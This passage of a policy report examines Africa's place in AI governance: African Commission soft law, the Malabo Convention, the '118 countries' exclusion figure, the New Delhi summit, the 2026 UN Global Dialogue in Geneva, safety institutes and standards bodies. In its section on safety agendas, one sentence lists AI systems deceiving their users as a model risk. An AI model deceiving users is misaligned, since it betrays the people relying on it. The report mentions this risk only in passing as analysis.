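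Ilori's proposed desks would depend on institutions that are also behind in their work. In October 2025, 30 of the 38 national and specialised human rights institutions affiliated with the Commission had overdue activity reports, according to the *Final communiqué of the 85th ordinary session* (2025). ICNL says that national human rights institutions have not been actively monitoring internet access or online privacy, let alone AI.

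The Commission has started to improve how it tracks whether states carry out its decisions. At its October 2025 session it considered a baseline report on how far states had implemented its decisions on complaints since 1994, and in July 2026 it reviewed draft guidelines for a database of its recommendations. Penalties are harder, because the Commission cannot fine or punish a state. Uganda's election shutdown in January 2026 went against a standard the Commission had set in 2019. The title of Dersso's essay for the Charter's anniversary in October 2026, *Between normative successes and persistent empirical deficits* (2026), describes this record fairly.

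The alternative is a treaty, but many states might not ratify it. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014, but the convention didn't get the 15 ratifications it needed to come into force until 2023. An AI convention that took as long would come into force in the mid-2030s at the earliest.

Experts at a closed meeting in Pretoria in July 2025 disagreed about what form a possible international bill of rights for AI should take, according to Ayalew's *Pretoria Consultations*. Some wanted a binding instrument. Others expected states to resist a treaty and preferred declarations, resolutions or guidelines, which could still carry moral and political weight. A few questioned whether international law could help at all while cooperation between states was weakening and governments were allying themselves with technology billionaires. Participants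 spoke on condition of anonymity, so the published account does not show who held which view.

National courts are more likely than the Commission to enforce soft law. On 16 February 2024 a Federal High Court in Abuja ruled that the 2019 Declaration is binding, in a case that Media Rights Agenda brought against Nigeria's attorney-general. The African School on Internet Governance reports the ruling in its presentation *African Declaration and the Declaration of Principles* (2024). Nigeria is a favourable case because it made the African Charter part of national law by legislation in 1983, and one trial court's ruling does not settle the question for other countries. But the judge could apply the Declaration without a new treaty or regulator.

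This is the best argument for soft law on AI. The Commission could issue short guidelines interpreting the existing Charter on, for example, police use of facial recognition. Lawyers could cite them in national courts while governments debated a convention. Junck's remedies fit this approach because they include support for litigation, regional model frameworks and implementation plans with clear responsibilities. But Junck warns that many courts lack money or independence, so guidelines would protect people least in the countries where governments are most likely to misuse the technology.

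## How far is Africa left out of international AI rule-making?

Most African states did not belong to the smaller groups of countries that adopted the first international principles on AI, but they take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every government. African governments have gained a place in AI diplomacy since 2024, but there is little evidence so far that they change its results.

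### The figure of 118 countries

People who say Africa is left out often cite a finding that 118 countries are outside international AI governance. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a group of experts formed in October 2023. The group chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which governments had endorsed each one:

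- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declaration of the Bletchley summit (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)

Only the G7 countries were party to all seven. Of the 118 countries that were party to none, 48 were African. A country did not count as a party just because it belonged to the AU or the EU.

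| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The figure of 118 countries is high because the experts left out the UN's own texts (UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024). With those included, almost every country would have counted as a participant. Including closed clubs such as the G7 did not inflate the figure. A country is among the 118 only if it is missing from all seven lists, so adding a list can never raise the number. A government can also endorse a declaration without helping to write it, so the count may understate how many African states were left out of the drafting.

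People who repeat the figure often drop these limits. In Rwanda's *New Times*, Bizimungu attributed it to the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, and wrote that the 118 had not participated in "any global AI governance discussions". Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian ambassador, told reporters in July 2026 that not long ago more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs at all, according to the transcript in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Both statements overstate the exclusion, because African states belong to UNESCO and the General Assembly, which had already adopted texts on AI.

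The count also stops in mid-2024. The AU signed the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and two larger meetings followed in 2026.

### The India AI Impact Summit

The summit in New Delhi, from 16 to 21 February 2026, was supposed to promote cooperation among Global South countries. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, found few Africans in its high-level sessions. Two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Rwanda also co-chaired the working group on human capital. African start-ups exhibited their products, but Nalwoga writes that the organisers largely sidelined the continent's civil society groups, academics and business leaders.

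By Nalwoga's count, 11 African countries endorsed the summit's declaration. By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). African states made up about 12% of the endorsers, although they are 28% of the UN's members. If the UN experts added this declaration to their seven initiatives, at least 37 of the 54 African countries would still be party to none of the eight.

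Nalwoga suggests that the organisers consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match African priorities. But Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, and African governments could presumably have done the same. Some may have disliked the text, and others may never have considered it. Nalwoga also mentions a lack of money on the African side to attend global meetings regularly, and weak coordination among African governments, companies and civil society.

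Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* is somewhat more positive about the summit. Wider participation helped move its agenda towards development and broader access to AI. But civil society and academics had limited influence over the agenda and decisions, and they seem to have affected what people discussed more than what governments agreed.

### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

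The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. In its press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the ITU promised every government "an equal seat" and said developing countries would help shape the outcomes.

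Several African leaders spoke in the opening plenary, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. The head of Libya's Presidential Council said he was conveying a unified African position. He wanted African countries to help design the rules, and objected to others exploiting African data while Africans gained nothing. He said Africa has 1.4 billion people and less than 2% of the world's data centres.

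Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough and called for enforceable national and supranational rules, with audits and remedies. Lesotho's deputy prime minister, whose country chairs the AU's committee on communications and ICT, preferred to build on existing sector regulators. She also wanted help organising scattered public records into data that AI systems can use.

Zambia's ambassador spoke for a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building. The group wants AI developers to obey the laws of every country where people use their technology, particularly laws on data and information security. That would give African states more control over foreign companies, but it could also help governments enforce the vague speech offences that Ilori warns about.

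These speakers agreed that Africa needs more skills, data and infrastructure, but differed on whether the main rules should be international or national. They had no chance to settle this in the plenary because they read their statements in turn. The organisers had warned that microphones would switch off when the time ran out, and Congo's foreign minister was cut off partway through a sentence about global consensus.

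The Dialogue produced no treaty or joint declaration. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, promised a summary of the discussions and a voluntary online hub for partnerships. Governments are to decide on "common understandings" at the next session, in New York in May 2027, with the summary and the UN scientific panel's report as their starting point.

The summary does reflect what African governments asked for. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists four areas of agreement:

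- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The ITU reports that in written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. African states can claim part of the credit for the emphasis on capacity-building, but the G77 and China, a much larger bloc of developing countries, also demanded it.

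Nobody has yet promised money for a global AI fund. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for one. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, expected the fund to exist before the next Dialogue but could not say how large it would be. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* that in September, South Africa wanted the Assembly to commit to developing a global framework.

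### Which harms count as a safety problem

Governments can attend a meeting and still find that others have already defined the problem. Liz Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this has happened with AI safety. She works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

She distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system among particular people. For example, a credit-scoring system may exclude informal workers, or a welfare system may offer no way to appeal. A model can pass every safety test in the country where it was built and still cause harm elsewhere, because the language, institutions and users are different.

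Much of the testing happens in AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to evaluate the most advanced models. The institutes often get access to these models through voluntary arrangements with developers. Few countries in the Global South belong to the institutes' international network, though Kenya does. Most other African governments must rely on test results from abroad, and those tests seldom cover African languages.

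Her best example is medical translation. The UN's scientific panel reported cases in which AI systems translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A test in English would never reveal that error, and a clinic using the system might learn of it only after a patient had followed the instructions. But the example weakens the claim in her title, because a global body noticed this harm and told governments about it in Geneva. The panel also found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South.

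Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the AU, because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford a sophisticated one of their own. It could test imported systems in African languages and give African negotiators their own evidence. It would do less about a welfare system that allows no appeals, since that is usually the fault of the government running it. Africans also have reason to care about model risks, since a cyberattack on a hospital or bank can come from anywhere.

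### Technical standards

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 117 AI standards from the main international bodies by June 2024, up from three in 2018. It also found that the bodies had not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The experts who write those definitions influence what a developer has to test, and whether a failure in Hausa or Amharic counts against a product.

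Membership lists can exaggerate a country's role in setting international AI standards. At the International Organization for Standardization, a national standards body can join a committee as a participating member, which is expected to vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which receives documents and may comment. Even a participating member has little influence on a text if it cannot pay experts to follow the drafting for several years.

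African countries could share the work. For example, Kenya's experts might follow the standards on testing and South Africa's the standards on data, and each group could brief the other national bodies before a vote. Bilel Jamoussi, an ITU standards official whom Bizimungu interviewed, considers technical standards and local expertise crucial to AI governance. He suggests that a continental AI body could help unify African policies.

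### Could the AU negotiate for the continent?

The case for a common position is strongest at the UN, where African states hold 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. The Assembly set up the Dialogue by consensus, and a bloc that large could delay or reshape a similar text. The bloc has much less power over the G7 or a company in California.

Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* recommends that African delegations insist on the AU AI Strategy as their common reference point. Otherwise states will keep negotiating one by one with much stronger powers, which can divide them by offering incentives to some and not others. A government that is offered a data centre in exchange for access to its minerals may well accept before the AU has agreed on any terms.

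So far, African states have not acted as a bloc. In Geneva, the Libyan leader spoke of a unified position, and Lesotho endorsed a statement by the UN's African Group. But only 11 African countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. States with an agreed policy would probably have all signed or all refused. Their interests also differ. Rwanda wants to become a global centre for AI research, which is easier if data can move freely across borders, while Nigeria is pushing for more national control of data.

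The AU would also need its members to carry out what it negotiated, but their overdue human rights reports and slow ratification of the Malabo Convention are not encouraging. Other negotiators who know this record have less reason to make concessions in return for African promises.

African leaders have gained some prominent posts. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* that eight of the new commission's members are African and that President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a co-chair. These seats would be more useful if African governments first agreed on what to ask for.

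A co-chair of the UN Dialogue may have more influence than a commissioner, because the co-chairs write the summary that informs the next round of talks. The 2027 co-chairs come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. No African has held the role, though after two appointments that could easily be chance.

### Exclusion within Africa

A stronger AU would mainly help governments. African civil society groups face separate obstacles, and five coalitions described some of them after the Geneva meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions found few opportunities to engage directly with governments and asked the organisers to help participants, especially those from the Global South, get visas. They also said women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented.

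Meetings in Africa can remove the need for a European visa. Jamoussi called the 2025 Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali a good example of the continent's growing involvement. But a digital rights group that criticises its own government may be no more welcome at a summit run by African officials than at one in New Delhi.

Some groups therefore work through international coalitions. Before the Geneva meeting, CIPESA (2026) published a joint statement in which the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called for AI governance based on human rights and public participation. Such coalitions give African organisations an audience that their own governments do not control, although the organisations have to share the text with groups from other continents.

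The Stimson Center's policy brief argues that better representation abroad would still leave African countries with much to do at home. Research ICT Africa wants states to create independent bodies that can enforce AI rules and offer redress, because some governments both regulate AI and use it themselves. Ethiopia's draft law would write this conflict of interest into statute.

National oversight also has limits. A regulator in Maseru can order a ministry to let people appeal against an automated decision, but it has little chance of making a foreign developer hand over its test results without an international agreement or neighbours willing to make the same demand.
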